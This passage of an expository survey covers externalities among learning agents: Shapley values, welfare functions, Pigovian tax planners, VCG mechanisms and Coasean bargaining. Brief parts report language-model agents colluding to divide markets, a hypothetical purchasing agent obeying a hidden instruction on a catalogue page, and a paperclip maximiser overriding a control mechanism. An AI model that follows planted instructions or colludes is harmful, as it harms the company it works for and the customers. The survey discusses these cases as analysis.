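Externalities between groups make an agent's contribution ambiguous. Suppose agents 1 and 2 are worth 10 together. If agent 2 leaves and works alone, agent 1 is worth 4, but if agent 2 joins agent 3, agent 1 faces a stronger rival and is worth only 1. Agent 2's contribution to the pair is 6 in the first case and 9 in the second. Measuring an agent's contribution against its absence therefore requires specifying where the agent goes.

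Skibski and colleagues give each destination a probability and average the agent's contribution over them. Agent 2's contribution is 6 if it always leaves to work alone, as one earlier proposal assumed, and 7.5 if both destinations are equally likely, as another assumed. They prove that, for any choice of probabilities, Shapley's four properties again determine a single way to divide the total. They also give a method for estimating the shares from random orders and partitions. The probabilities still have to be chosen, as does the baseline for a single agent.

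A designer may instead want the partition with the highest total value. Ten agents can divide into groups in 115,975 ways, and externalities can give a group a different value in each partition that contains it. In *Coalition Structure Generation in Multi-Agent Systems with Positive and Negative Externalities*, Rahwan, Michalak and colleagues determined the minimum search needed to guarantee a solution within a known factor of the best. Their algorithm improves this guarantee the longer it runs, and it was orders of magnitude faster than earlier ones. A fuller version followed in *Anytime coalition structure generation in multi-agent systems with positive or negative externalities* (2012).

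Knowing the sign of the externalities makes such a search easier. If they are all positive, a group is worth least when the outsiders are all separate and most when they form a single group. Its worth in any other partition lies between these two values. Even so, *From Necklaces to Coalitions* (2026) reports that most work on forming coalitions leaves out externalities.

### Adding up over the agents affected

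So far, welfare has been the sum of the agents' rewards. Suppose an action changes two other agents' rewards from 1 and 9 to 4 and 5, and leaves the acting agent's reward unchanged. The sum of the two rewards falls from 10 to 9, so the action is harmful by that measure. But their minimum rises from 1 to 4 and their product rises from 9 to 20, so it is beneficial by either of those. The minimum depends only on the worst-off agent. The product scales with the proportional change in each reward, so quadrupling one agent's reward outweighs nearly halving the other's.

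The result also depends on how the designer wrote the rewards. An agent's best policy stays the same if the designer multiplies its rewards by ten, or adds 10 to its total reward whatever it does, but either change can reverse the judgement:

| First agent's rewards | Rewards before and after | Sum | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As written | (1, 9) → (4, 5) | 10 → 9 | 1 → 4 | 9 → 20 |
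| Multiplied by 10 | (10, 9) → (40, 5) | 19 → 45 | 9 → 5 | 90 → 200 |
| Increased by 10 | (11, 9) → (14, 5) | 20 → 19 | 9 → 5 | 99 → 70 |

Multiplying the first agent's rewards makes the action a benefit by the sum and a harm by the minimum. The action still raises the product by the same proportion, so it remains a benefit by that measure. Adding a constant instead leaves the change in the sum the same but reverses the result for both the minimum and the product. The agents behave identically in all three rows, so nobody could find the right scale by watching them.

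One way to make rewards comparable is to express them all in a shared unit, such as money. This works well when the rewards are already costs and revenues. But if they represent what people want, a rich person may offer more than a poor one for the same benefit, and the sum will then give more weight to what the rich want.

Another approach is to normalise the rewards, for example by setting each agent's worst possible result to 0 and its best to 1. If the first agent's rewards can range from 0 to 10 and the second's from 0 to 20, the action raises the first agent's normalised reward from 0.1 to 0.4 and lowers the second's from 0.45 to 0.25. Their sum rises from 0.55 to 0.65, so the action now counts as a benefit. Normalising removes the effect of multiplying an agent's rewards by a positive number or adding a constant to them, but it makes the result depend on outcomes that may never occur.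 If the first agent could also win a jackpot of 100, its normalised reward would rise only from 0.01 to 0.04, and the action would count as a harm again.

The designer can also choose a welfare function explicitly, including any weights on particular agents. Difference rewards work with any such function, but the choice affects how well agents can learn. If W is the minimum across agents, an agent gets no credit for helping anyone but the worst-off agent, so most agents may receive little useful feedback.

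When social welfare is the product of rewards, even separable effects do not add up. Suppose one agent raises the first reward from 1 to 4 and another lowers the second from 9 to 5. The first change alone would raise the product by 27 and the second alone would lower it by 4, which gives a total of +23, but together they raise it by 11. The agents' Shapley values are 21 and −10, which do add up to 11.

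A system may end up with a welfare function even if its designer never chooses one. Lee and colleagues cite research in which language models often put efficiency ahead of equality when allocating resources over long tasks. Those allocations could count as an improvement if welfare is the sum of rewards, but as a loss if it is the minimum reward.

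## Harm to those who have no reward in the model

The sum, minimum and product of rewards all leave out anyone who has no reward. Suppose the two factories move to separate rivers, so that neither affects the other. Each still earns 10q − q² from q units, but each unit now costs people downstream 4, and those people do not appear in the model. Each factory makes five units and earns 25.

The measures built on the agents' rewards are all zero. Neither factory changes the other's reward, so the external effects and marginal externalities are zero. Hua and colleagues' shortfall is also zero, because five units each is the joint plan with the highest total reward. But the people downstream lose 40. If W included them, it would be 50 − 40 = 10 with five units each, and it would peak at 18 with three units each.

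Leaving somebody out of the model can also make their loss look like a benefit. Ng and colleagues simulated two oil refineries bidding for 15,000 pollution permits in a series of second-price auctions, in which the winner pays the loser's bid. When each refinery bid what the permits were worth to it, the two together paid $11.2 million for permits and made $8.4 million in profit. Q-learning agents that learned from their own profit made about $9 million each, and the average permit price settled at $100, or $1.5 million for all the permits. Agents that learned from their joint profit drove the price to zero, so they made $19.49 million together and the seller received nothing. These agents never exchanged messages and observed only how many permits each held.

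When one refinery bids less, the other saves money, so a model that includes only the two bidders records a positive external effect. But profits and permit revenue together came to about $19.5 million in all three cases, so the refineries gained what the permit seller lost. The permit price doesn't measure the harm from pollution either, since the cap stayed at 15,000 tons whether a permit cost $100 or nothing. Lee and colleagues cite research in which language-model agents in competitive markets colluded and divided the market between them without being instructed to. The agents' customers, like the permit seller, would bear a loss that a model of only the agents' rewards leaves out.

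### Putting the people downstream into the model

The simplest remedy is to give the affected party a reward. Ng and colleagues suggest representing a shared pool of resources as an "agent" that has no actions and whose reward depends on how much the others consume. In the factory example, a third agent with a reward of −4(q₁ + q₂) could represent the people downstream. Then, when a factory goes from three units to five, its external effect is −8, and a charge equal to the harm leads it to stop at three.

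A designer could instead leave the list of agents unchanged and subtract the harm from W. Maheshwari and colleagues' social cost and Wolpert and Tumer's world utility both allow this. As long as W is a sum, the incentives are the same as when an agent is added. However, adding an agent also records who bears the loss, which a designer needs to know to compensate them or to use a W that depends on the worst-off party.

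Under either remedy, somebody has to supply the figure of 4. The table shows what happens if the designer charges the factories for the wrong amount of harm:

| Harm per unit assumed by the designer | Output of each factory | Actual welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 4 | 3 | 18 |
| 8 | 1 | 10 |

Estimating the harm at half its true value recovers three quarters of the welfare lost by ignoring it, but estimating it at twice its true value recovers none.

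Ng and colleagues charge the refineries $190 a ton for greenhouse gases, a figure taken from outside the model. Without the charge, each refinery produces 100 million litres of fuel a day. Together they make $40 million, but their emissions do $57.5 million of harm at $190 a ton. With the charge, emissions fall by more than 90% and the refineries keep about $17.4 million after paying for the harm. Neither refinery affects the other's profit, so the $190 could not have been derived from their rewards.

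### Who reports the loss?

A Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism takes its figures from the agents' reports, so it can charge only for harm that somebody reports. If nobody reports on behalf of the people downstream, both factories make five units and pay nothing.

If the people downstream report honestly, the mechanism picks three units of output for each factory, and each factory pays 12, the harm from its own output. The people downstream also make a Clarke payment of 8, because the factories would have earned 50 without them instead of 42. Together with the 24 they still lose to pollution, this leaves them 32 worse off, which is better than losing 40. But fish and future generations can neither report a valuation nor pay.

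A representative could report the harm on behalf of those who have no reward in the model. However, the result that honest reporting is in the reporter's interest would not apply, because it assumes that the reporter also bears the loss and makes the payment. A representative who pays nothing could claim a harm of 12 per unit, and the mechanism would then shut both factories. If the representative had to make the Clarke payment, that claim would cost 50, which would discourage exaggeration, but the representative would need a budget. If the factories provided that budget, the representative would be tempted to report too little harm.

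### Caring about what others can do afterwards

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, in *Be Considerate*, build concern for others into the agent's own reward. In their basic setting, one agent learns to do a task, and once it has finished, others act in whatever state it has left behind. The agent need not know who they are. It has a set of possible value functions V, each giving the future return that somebody could expect from a given state, and a probability P(V) for each. At every step before the last, its reward is α₁r₁. When it finishes in state s′, its reward is

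α₁ r₁ + γ α₂ Σ_V P(V) V(s′)

Here r₁ is the agent's original reward, γ is the discount factor, and the "caring coefficients" α₁ and α₂ are the weights on itself and on others. Because V is a future return, it also reflects what people are able to do. If the agent leaves with the only key to a workshop, V falls for the next person who needs it.

The probabilities add up to 1, so the formula averages over the others. If there are five other people, each with one equally likely value function, α₂ must be five times α₁ for the agent to give each of them as much weight as itself. With a smaller α₂, the agent undervalues its effects on them.

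Earlier researchers tried to make agents safer by penalising side effects, which are changes to the surroundings that are not part of the task. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues cite a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues that treats avoiding side effects as a proxy for the real aim of preventing negative externalities, since an agent has no reason to avoid a change that everybody welcomes. The caring formula separates side effects from externalities, because a side effect changes the agent's reward only if it changes somebody's V.

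Suppose a robot passes through a gate and can leave it open or shut it again. A walker and a farmer, each with probability ½, will come by later. The table compares the formula with two variants from the same paper. One uses the lowest V instead of the average. The other replaces V(s′) with the smaller of V(s′) and V(s₀), where s₀ is the initial state, so that only losses count.

| | Gate shut, as the robot found it | Gate left open |
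|---|---|---|
| Walker's V | 5 | 8 |
| Farmer's V | 5 | 4 |
| Average | 5 | 6 |
| Lowest | 5 | 4 |
| Average, counting only losses | 5 | 4.5 |

With the average, the robot leaves the gate open because the walker gains more than the farmer loses. With either variant, it shuts the gate. If the farmer also preferred the gate open, no version would give the robot a reason to shut it, but a penalty on all changes still would. The last row uses the initial state as a baseline. Unlike the baselines in difference rewards, this one affects the agent's choice, because gains above it earn nothing.

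Some earlier methods also measured only whether the agent reduced its own future abilities. A drone that fences off a footpath can still fly over the fence, so such a method would record no loss, even though walkers can no longer use the path.

In one experiment, two agents each needed the same key to build a box. One agent learned with a caring coefficient, while the other followed fixed rules. (Both acted at the same time, so the learning agent's reward included the other's reward at each step instead of a value at the end.) With α₁ set to 1, the results depended on α₂:

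| α₂ | Learning agent's reward | Other agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 1/90 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

Returning the key lowers the learning agent's reward by 1 and spares the other agent a loss of 90, so even a very small weight on the other agent is enough to make the learning agent return it. At weights above 1, the learning agent also lets the other use the key first, which transfers 8 points to the other without changing the total.

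Giving one party too much weight can lower welfare. In another example, a neighbour loses 20 whenever somebody walks through the garden. An agent that gives the neighbour a weight of 1 takes the longer path around it. At a weight of 10, the agent also gives up 50 to build a fence that forces a third agent to go around. The fence saves the neighbour only 20, so welfare falls.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that they have no method for obtaining realistic value functions or for putting different people's values on one scale. The formula can also give an agent a reason never to finish, because the agent is penalized for harming others only when it finishes. They prove that this cannot happen if there is no discounting, all the agent's own rewards are negative and it always has some way to finish. Anyone whose value function is missing from the set, such as the people downstream,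 gets no weight.

### The paperclip maximiser

In a well-known thought experiment, an AI system whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible turns everything it can reach into paperclips. Ng and colleagues argue that a mechanism like theirs could prevent this where several powerful agents share an environment. The mechanism must choose between making more paperclips and stopping production. As production grows, each extra paperclip brings the paperclip maker less reward, while the other agents, whose welfare is now under threat, place more value on stopping production. At some point, the combined value they place on stopping exceeds the value the paperclip maker places on continuing, and the mechanism stops production.

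The first half of this argument assumes that the maximiser's reward diminishes, but the maximiser is dangerous precisely when the thousandth ton of paperclips matters to it as much as the first. In that case, the outcome depends on the others' valuations, and therefore on who can submit one. Suppose the next batch is worth 50 to the maximiser and would harm seven people by 10 each. Welfare would fall by 20, so production should stop. If only four of the seven can report their losses, the mechanism counts a loss of 40, allows the batch and charges the maximiser 40.

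The units also matter. A maximiser that reports a thousand points per paperclip will outweigh everyone else unless it has to give up something scarce that it also values.

Ng and colleagues say their argument depends on a more or less level playing field. If one superintelligent agent's welfare dominates everyone else's, production will stop only when that agent wants it to. They also see no way to enforce the mechanism outside platforms built for it, and they present it as an addition to controls on each agent's goals. That seems to me an accurate description of its role, but it means the mechanism offers the least protection against a dominant superintelligent agent, which is the case that makes the thought experiment alarming.

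### When outsiders do not know the rewards

Outsiders rarely know what rewards a company used to train a language-model agent, and the agent's behaviour also depends on its instructions. Without knowing r_i, they cannot calculate the uncaptured effect, ΔW − Δr_i, but they can still try to estimate the harm.

Aiersilan and Savitt (2026), in *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems*, do this in a simulation framework called SWARM. They give each interaction between two agents a score and convert it into p, the probability that the interaction was beneficial. If a harmful interaction does harm h to the wider system, the expected harm is (1 − p)h. In their basic settings, the two agents gain 2 between them from a beneficial interaction and lose 1 from a harmful one, and h is 2. Leaving out fees, transfers and reputation, each agent's payoff is

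½ [2p − (1 − p)] − ρ(1 − p)h

where ρ is the share of the expected harm that the agent bears. They tried six values of ρ, with five runs of each. The table shows four of them. "Toxicity" is the average of 1 − p over the interactions that agents accepted.

| ρ | Toxicity | Reported welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.315 | 262.14 |
| 0.3 | 0.315 | 163.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.315 | 97.32 |
| 1 | 0.315 | −67.51 |

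Raising ρ cut payoffs and made the interactions no safer. Aiersilan and Savitt conclude that full internalisation makes the system unsustainable at this level of harm, but the fall in welfare seems to come from how the harm is counted. Each agent bears a share ρ of the harm, so at ρ = 1 the pair's total payoff subtracts the same harm twice. For example, in an interaction with p = 0.7, the pair gains 1.1 and the expected harm is 0.6, so the interaction is worth 0.5 whatever ρ is. But the two payoffs add up to 1.1 when ρ is 0, 0.5 when it is 0.5 and −0.1 when it is 1. By the same reasoning, if welfare counted the harm once, it would be about 97 in every row, which is the figure reported for ρ = 0.5.

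Toxicity stayed the same because the agents followed scripts and could not respond to the charge. If they had been able to refuse interactions, ρ would have mattered. Counting the harm, an interaction is worth having when p is above 0.6. An agent that bears none of the harm gains from any interaction with p above about 0.33. An agent that bears half gains only above 0.6, the same threshold as for the interaction as a whole. An agent that bears all of it gains only above about 0.71, so it would refuse some worthwhile interactions. Aiersilan and Savitt attribute the collapse to the lack of adaptation. In a companion simulation with ρ = 1, they let the threshold for accepting interactions adapt, and report 34% lower toxicity and 137% higher welfare than with a fixed threshold.

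A more basic problem is that the score used to estimate p relies only on signals from the interaction itself. It combines progress on the task, the amount of rework, rejections and reports of tool misuse, and the other agent's engagement. If two selling agents smoothly agree to fix prices, they will score well and the estimated harm will be low, however much their customers lose. The score can also misjudge the agents' own conduct. Agents instructed to be safe were rated slightly more toxic because the scoring treated their cautious language as a lack of cooperation.

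### Purchasing agents and electricity bills

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) uses the term "externality of action" for harm that an AI agent does to outsiders by acting in the world. In its hypothetical example, a company's purchasing agent reads a supplier's catalogue page containing a hidden instruction to ignore a rival's quotes. The agent then places forty orders at 20% above the market price before anyone reviews them.

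They list the supplier, the rival, the company and possibly its workers as outsiders to the decision to delegate. By the definitions used so far, most of the effect on them is not an externality that needs correcting. The company gave the agent its authority, and the supplier gains what the company overpays and many of the sales the rival loses. The clearest harm to third parties would be to the workers, if the goods were less safe.

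The example does show why blame is hard to assign. The orders depended on the page, the system that retrieved it, the model that followed it and the company's rules for the agent. Removing any one of these would have prevented the loss, so each has an effect equal to the whole, like the agents in Escape Room. Darapaneni and colleagues also propose a formula:

expected harm = probability of failure × exposure × authority × propagation

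Exposure is the value at risk, authority is how much the agent may change without a human, and propagation is how many further steps follow before somebody notices. The paper presents this as a conceptual model and notes that nobody has yet measured harm per unreviewed action or propagation in a real deployment.

Some costs of AI fall on outsiders whatever the agents do. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) gives the effect of data centres on nearby residents as one of its main examples. In Ohio, a utility told residential customers to expect a $27 increase in their electricity bills in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres. That figure does not isolate the externality, because some of the increase may be an ordinary price effect, in which the customers' loss is a gain to electricity producers. But utilities also build capacity for data centres in advance,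 and if demand falls short, they may recover the cost from other customers. Ohio now requires large data centres to pay for at least 85% of the capacity they contract for, for up to 12 years, even if they use less.

A tax has to target something measurable, and the choice of target affects which harm it reduces. According to Faivre and Cen, a tax on electricity use would encourage AI companies to save energy, while one on reserved capacity would encourage steadier demand. Utilities already record water and electricity use, but the harm to writers and artists whose work goes into training data is much harder to trace, so a government might instead offer tax credits to companies that compensate them. A credit based on the total amount paid would favour a few large licensing deals, whereas one based on the number of people paid would favour many small payments.

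## Taxes and bargaining built on the measures

An agent's external effect usually can't be measured directly, so Hua and colleagues have the tax rates learned by trial and error. Their method, Learning Optimal Pigovian Tax (LOPT), adds a program to the game that acts as a central tax planner and learns the rates. Other researchers follow Ronald Coase and let the agents pay one another instead.

### A planner that learns tax rates

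Each step of LOPT works as follows:

1. The agents act, and each receives its local reward r_i.
2. The planner observes the state and everyone's actions, then sets a tax rate θ_i and an allowance rate δ_i for each agent.
3. Agent i pays the share θ_i of its reward into a common pot and receives the share δ_i of the pot.
4. The agents learn from their rewards after these transfers, and the planner learns from the total reward.

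Agent i's reward after the transfers is

r_i − θ_i r_i + δ_i Σ_j θ_j r_j

In the two-agent Escape Room, suppose agent 1 pulls the lever and gets −1 while agent 2 leaves and gets 10. If the planner taxes agent 2 at 30% and gives agent 1 all the revenue, agent 2 keeps 7 and agent 1 ends up with 2, which is more than agent 1 would get by standing still.

The planner can also save tax revenue in a "bank" and decide at each step how much of it to pay out. In Cleanup, it can therefore pay an agent for removing waste when nobody is picking apples. To keep the planner from hoarding, Hua and colleagues penalise it for any difference between the taxes and the allowances over an episode.

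The planner learns rates instead of computing them from the externality formula, so nobody has to know the best joint plan. Its neural network maps the state, actions, rewards and bank balance to rates. But the planner has to judge its rates by how the agents behave while they are still learning to respond to them. Maheshwari and colleagues addressed this by updating prices more slowly than the agents update, whereas LOPT updates the planner and the agents in the same round of training.

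### What the two theorems prove

In their first theorem, Hua and colleagues prove that, for any agent at any step, there are tax and allowance rates that reproduce the correction in their formula. The proof treats the other agents' actions as part of the environment. For an agent that causes harm, the proof sets the allowance to zero and the tax rate to E_i/r_i, the shortfall divided by the agent's reward.

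That rate is undefined when the reward is zero, and Hua and colleagues assume that the planner taxes agents only at steps when they have a reward. This excludes an important case in their own test, Escape Room, where an agent that stands still lowers the group's reward by 10 but has no reward to tax.

The theorem also covers only one agent at a time. E_i is never negative, so the formula's corrections all have the same sign, but balanced taxes and allowances must add up to zero. They can therefore match the formula for every agent only if all the corrections are zero, which means everyone is already following the best plan.

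In the second theorem, a planner whose rates maximise social welfare makes transfers that are "qualitatively equivalent" to the formula, if the agents' influence on one another is ignored. Hua and colleagues do not define this phrase, but in the proof it means that the transfers make every departure from the best plan unprofitable. They argue by contradiction. If some departure were still profitable, an agent would make it and welfare would fall, so a planner with other rates could achieve higher welfare.

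Even if we accept this argument, it shows only that the transfers are large enough to deter departures. It does not show how large they are, whether the planner will find the best rates, or whether the agents will learn to follow the plan. Ignoring the agents' influence on one another also removes much of what makes a social dilemma hard. For example, pulling the lever is useful only if another agent is heading for the door.

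The proof also compares an agent's after-tax reward for departing from the plan with its reward for following the plan before any allowance. Pulling the lever gives −1 before transfers, so standing still would have to give less than −1 after tax. The transfer formula cannot achieve this, because it can take at most a share of the other agent's loss of 1 from an agent that stands still. Yet an allowance of 3 for pulling the lever solves the problem, so a planner can maximise welfare without meeting the condition in the proof.

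### Results in Escape Room and Cleanup

The best possible total in Escape Room is 9 with two agents and 8 with three. (The paper prints them the other way around.) LOPT quickly reached the best total in both versions, and its agents escaped in a single step. Ordinary learning agents failed completely. Agents that could give one another rewards did better, but their results varied a lot. The next best method was Yang and colleagues' LIO, in which each agent learns how to reward the others. Its total came close to the best possible but fluctuated as agents stopped cooperating.

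Ordinary agents can fail here even when they learn well. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* makes this point about traffic, where drivers who each learn well can still settle on a poor flow, and improving it requires a road toll rather than a better optimiser.

In Cleanup, Hua and colleagues tested two agents on a small map and on a larger one where apples grew more slowly. LOPT came close to the best total on both. LIO did not learn an efficient policy once the agents could turn around, which its original tests had not allowed. Several methods that did well on the small map, including inequality-averse agents, did much worse on the larger one.

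With five agents on an even larger map, LOPT collected more than the three methods that had scaled best. In one episode, two agents only picked apples and paid heavy taxes, a third only cleaned and received large allowances, and the other two both picked apples and cleaned.

These are good results for a central planner that can see everything and move rewards between agents, but they are weaker evidence for the theory of externalities behind it, because most of the competing methods had no such planner. A better test of the theory would have compared LOPT with a planner that had the same powers but a different rationale, such as the AI Economist, an earlier system for learning income taxes that inspired LOPT's design. Hua and colleagues also set LOPT's learning rate ten times higher than LIO's in Escape Room, which makes it hard to compare how fast the two methods learn.

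### Does a higher total show that the tax equals the externality?

Escape Room is simple enough to check by hand. Suppose agent 2 pays agent 1 a fixed amount when the escape succeeds. The table shows what happens at different amounts.

| Payment to agent 1 | Agent 1 (lever) | Agent 2 (door) | Total | Would either rather stand still? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 10 | 9 | Agent 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 8 | 9 | Neither |
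| 5.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 9 | Neither |
| 9 | 8 | 1 | 9 | Neither |
| 11 | 10 | −1 | 9 | Agent 2 |

Any payment between 1 and 10 makes the escape worthwhile for both agents. The planner's reward is 9 for any payment in that range, so the planner has no reason to prefer one over another.

Agent 1's external effect, compared with standing still, is 11. A payment of that size from agent 2 would break up the escape, so a planner that balances its budget must choose a smaller one. Hua and colleagues' formula gives zero for both agents when they follow the plan, which is too little. The planner therefore needs a payment between these two values.

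A high total shows only that the transfers fall within a workable range, not that they measure one agent's effect on another. Hua and colleagues describe the tax on the agent that leaves as a charge for a negative externality, but walking through the door does not harm the other agent. The tax is better understood as a way to fund the allowance.

Researchers can test a learned tax more directly in a model where they already know the best tax. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes such a test of the AI Economist in a one-step economy, where the economist Emmanuel Saez's formula gives the best income tax exactly. The learned tax matched it to within statistical noise. In a more complex simulation with four agents, the learned tax produced 8% more total welfare than a version of Saez's formula, and high-skilled agents learned to avoid tax by shifting their income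 over time. Hua and colleagues report no comparable check of LOPT's rates against known external effects.

### Coase's objection to naming a cause

All these taxes begin with an agent whose action affects others. Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, objected to this starting point. One of his examples is a confectioner whose machinery disturbs a doctor next door. The argument can be set out in four steps:

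1. The harm depends on both of them. If the doctor worked elsewhere, the vibrations would disturb nobody.
2. Protecting the doctor harms the confectioner, who has to give up some production.
3. Somebody therefore loses whichever of them the law protects. To call the confectioner the cause is to assume that the doctor has a right to quiet.
4. Welfare depends on which loss is larger, so a remedy should not assume in advance that the confectioner is the one who must change.

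The third step applies to the baseline used to measure an external effect. If we compare a factory's smoke with clean air, the smoke counts as a harm, and we are treating the neighbours as entitled to clean air. If we compare it with the factory's usual smoke, a reduction counts as a benefit that the factory provides, and we are treating the factory as entitled to pollute.

Coase also argued that a tax equal to the damage can lead the wrong party to adjust. In his example, a factory's smoke does $100 of damage a year. The factory could prevent it with a device that costs $90, or the residents could avoid it by moving, at a cost of $40. The total costs are:

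| | Residents stay | Residents move |
|---|---|---|
| **Factory smokes** | 100 | 40 |
| **Factory uses the device** | 90 | 130 |

If the residents stay, a factory that faces a tax of $100 will pay $90 for the device. The residents then have no reason to move, and the total cost is $50 higher than it needs to be.

The cheapest outcome is still possible under the tax. If the residents moved first, the damage and the tax would both fall to zero, and the factory would stop using the device. Both outcomes are equilibria, and aligned rewards often produce more than one. Coase suggested also taxing the residents for the cost their presence imposes on the factory. That tax would be $90, which would lead them to move.

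None of the one-step measures would produce this second tax. If we hold the factory's action fixed, the device costs $90 whether or not the residents are there, so the residents' external effect is zero. The $90 counts as their effect only if we include the factory's response to their presence. Reciprocity is therefore a reason to measure effects in both directions and to include how each party responds to the other.

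### The same incentives under either right

A defender of external-effect charges can accept that every baseline assigns a right but argue that the incentives are the same whichever right it assigns. For example, the factory earns 10q − q² and harms its neighbours by 4 per unit. If the neighbours have a right to clean air, the owner pays them 4 for each unit produced. If the owner has a right to produce the usual five units, the neighbours pay the owner 4 for each unit given up.

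| | Owner compensates neighbours | Neighbours pay owner |
|---|---|---|
| Owner maximises | 10q − q² − 4q | 10q − q² + 4(5 − q) |
| Output | 3 | 3 |
| Owner ends up with | 9 | 29 |
| Neighbours end up with | 0 | −20 |
| Total | 9 | 9 |

The owner's two formulas differ by a constant of 20, so three units is best under both. Who holds the right therefore affects who is richer, but not how much smoke there is.

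This reply works as long as the owner cannot move the baseline. If the neighbours paid for reductions from whatever the owner produced last year, the owner could produce eight units one year to collect 20 instead of 8 the next. Coase accepted that a polluter might do this, but thought such preliminary manoeuvres would not change the final outcome. Among agents that learn over many episodes, this preliminary stage could last a long time and do a lot of harm.

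### When bargaining reaches the best outcome

Coase went on to argue that the parties can find the best outcome themselves. His example is a cattle-raiser whose herd tramples a farmer's crops. Two steers destroy $3 worth of crops a year and three destroy $6 worth, so the third steer adds $3 of damage. If the cattle-raiser is liable, keeping the third steer means paying the farmer another $3. If not, the farmer will offer up to $3 for the cattle-raiser to give it up, and keeping it means forgoing that money. Either way, the cattle-raiser keeps the third steer only if it is worth more than its other costs plus $3.

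This result, later known as the Coase theorem, requires that rights are clearly defined and tradable, and that trading costs nothing. Textbook versions usually add that the parties know each other's gains and losses. Everyone affected must also be able to take part, and agreements must be enforceable. Coase did not think trading was free, and he argued that we should compare real arrangements by their total results, including what they cost to run.

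Scheid and colleagues cite a study of Danish waterworks that could pay farmers to pollute less. Bargaining there did not reach the efficient outcome, and the study attributed this to bargaining costs, strategic behaviour and missing information.

### Two firms that learn as they bargain

Scheid and colleagues drop the assumption that the parties know their payoffs. They model an upstream and a downstream firm that each face a bandit problem, in which a firm repeatedly chooses from a fixed set of actions and learns only from the rewards of the actions it chose. The upstream firm's reward depends on its own action, and the downstream firm's reward depends on both firms' actions.

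Scheid and colleagues measure performance by regret, the total reward lost by not making the best choice in every round. A firm has a no-regret policy if its average regret per round shrinks to zero. As in the earlier example, suppose clean production gives the upstream firm 0.6 and the downstream firm 0.8 on average, while dirty production gives them 0.9 and 0.1. An upstream firm with a no-regret policy learns to choose dirty production nearly always, so welfare is usually 1.0 per round instead of 1.4. After 10,000 rounds, the two firms together have lost nearly 4,000. Scheid and colleagues prove that without transfers, the loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds if the upstream firm has a single best action and that action is bad for welfare.

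If the downstream firm can offer payments, it needs to pay the upstream firm only what the upstream firm loses by producing cleanly, 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. The downstream firm then keeps 0.5 instead of 0.1. In general, the action that is best for the downstream firm after the payment also maximizes welfare. The welfare loss is at most the sum of the two firms' regrets, so if both firms learn well, average welfare approaches its maximum.

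The downstream firm does not know that the right payment is 0.3. Scheid and colleagues' method, BELGIC, finds it in two phases:

1. For each upstream action, the downstream firm searches for the lowest payment that works by repeatedly halving the range of possible payments. In the example, the upstream firm accepts 0.5, refuses 0.25 and accepts 0.375, so the range closes in on 0.3. The downstream firm repeats each offer for many rounds, because the upstream firm is still learning too and may refuse a good offer by mistake.
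2. The downstream firm subtracts the estimated payments, plus a small margin, from its rewards. It then uses an ordinary bandit algorithm to choose which upstream action to pay for and which action to take itself.

When both firms use UCB, a standard bandit algorithm, the welfare regret after T rounds grows at most like T^(3/4), apart from logarithmic factors. The bound on average regret per round therefore roughly halves when the number of rounds increases sixteenfold.

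That is slow. With ten actions and five million rounds, the settings behind this bound would allow up to 6.3 million rounds for the first phase alone. Scheid and colleagues' simulation used that many actions and rounds, so it presumably had other settings or ended its searches early. In the simulation, the upstream firm mostly chose action 5, its own best action, without transfers, and action 8, the best for welfare, with them. (The printed profit formulas do not give these optima, probably because of a typing error.)

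Their proof also assumes that the upstream firm judges each offer separately. A firm that planned ahead could refuse everything below 0.65 during the search and then collect 0.65 in every later round. The downstream firm would still agree, since it would keep 0.15 instead of 0.1. Scheid and colleagues exclude this behaviour by requiring the upstream firm to have low regret during each batch of offers. Welfare would still be high after such a bluff, but if both firms bluffed, they might never agree.

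*Online Decision-Making in Tree-Like Multi-Agent Games with Transfers* (2025) extends the approach to many agents arranged in a tree. Each agent's reward depends on its own action and those of the agents directly below it, and it pays only those agents. Suppose firm B can switch to clean production at a cost of 5, or only 2 if firm A first adapts its own process at a cost of 1. The switch is worth 4 to firm C. If C pays B 3 and B passes 1 on to A, then A and B break even, and C gains 1 without having to deal with A. According to Helou, the general result shows that such local payments are enough to steer everyone towards the best joint action.

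Helou's own paper extends the two phases to environments that change with the agent's actions. The principal first learns which payments work, then uses them to steer the agent over the long run. Helou proves that average welfare approaches its maximum if the agent has low regret and the principal explores enough. Exploration takes longer than in a bandit problem because actions also affect later states.

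### Contracts between agents

In *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2023), agents can agree on payments before they play. One agent proposes a contract, a rule that moves reward between agents depending on the state and their actions. Any agent can veto it. If all accept, the rule changes the rewards automatically, so no agent can break it.

In their prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get −1 each and two defectors get −2 each, while a lone defector gets 0 and the other agent gets −3. Under their sample contract, a defector pays the other agent 1.5. Defecting against a cooperator then gives −1.5, which is worse than the −1 from cooperating. Defecting reduces the other agent's reward by 2, but any payment above 1 would make cooperating the better choice, so here too a payment can change behaviour without equalling the harm.

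They prove that if the agents can observe everything and choose from a rich enough set of contracts, every equilibrium that doesn't rely on empty threats has the highest possible welfare. The proposer has to leave the others no worse off than without a contract, but it keeps the whole gain, so it wants the total to be as large as possible. The theorem no longer holds if two or more agents can make proposals, because an agent may steer the game towards a state where it can get more by rejecting another agent's offer.

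Christoffersen and colleagues trained agents under randomly chosen contracts for 90% of the episodes, then had them learn which contracts to propose and accept. They tested groups of two, four and eight agents in five games. Agents with contracts generally collected much more reward than agents that learned separately or could only give each other gifts. In the more complex games, they usually did at least as well as a single program controlling every agent, but the single program did better in a simple public goods game with many players.

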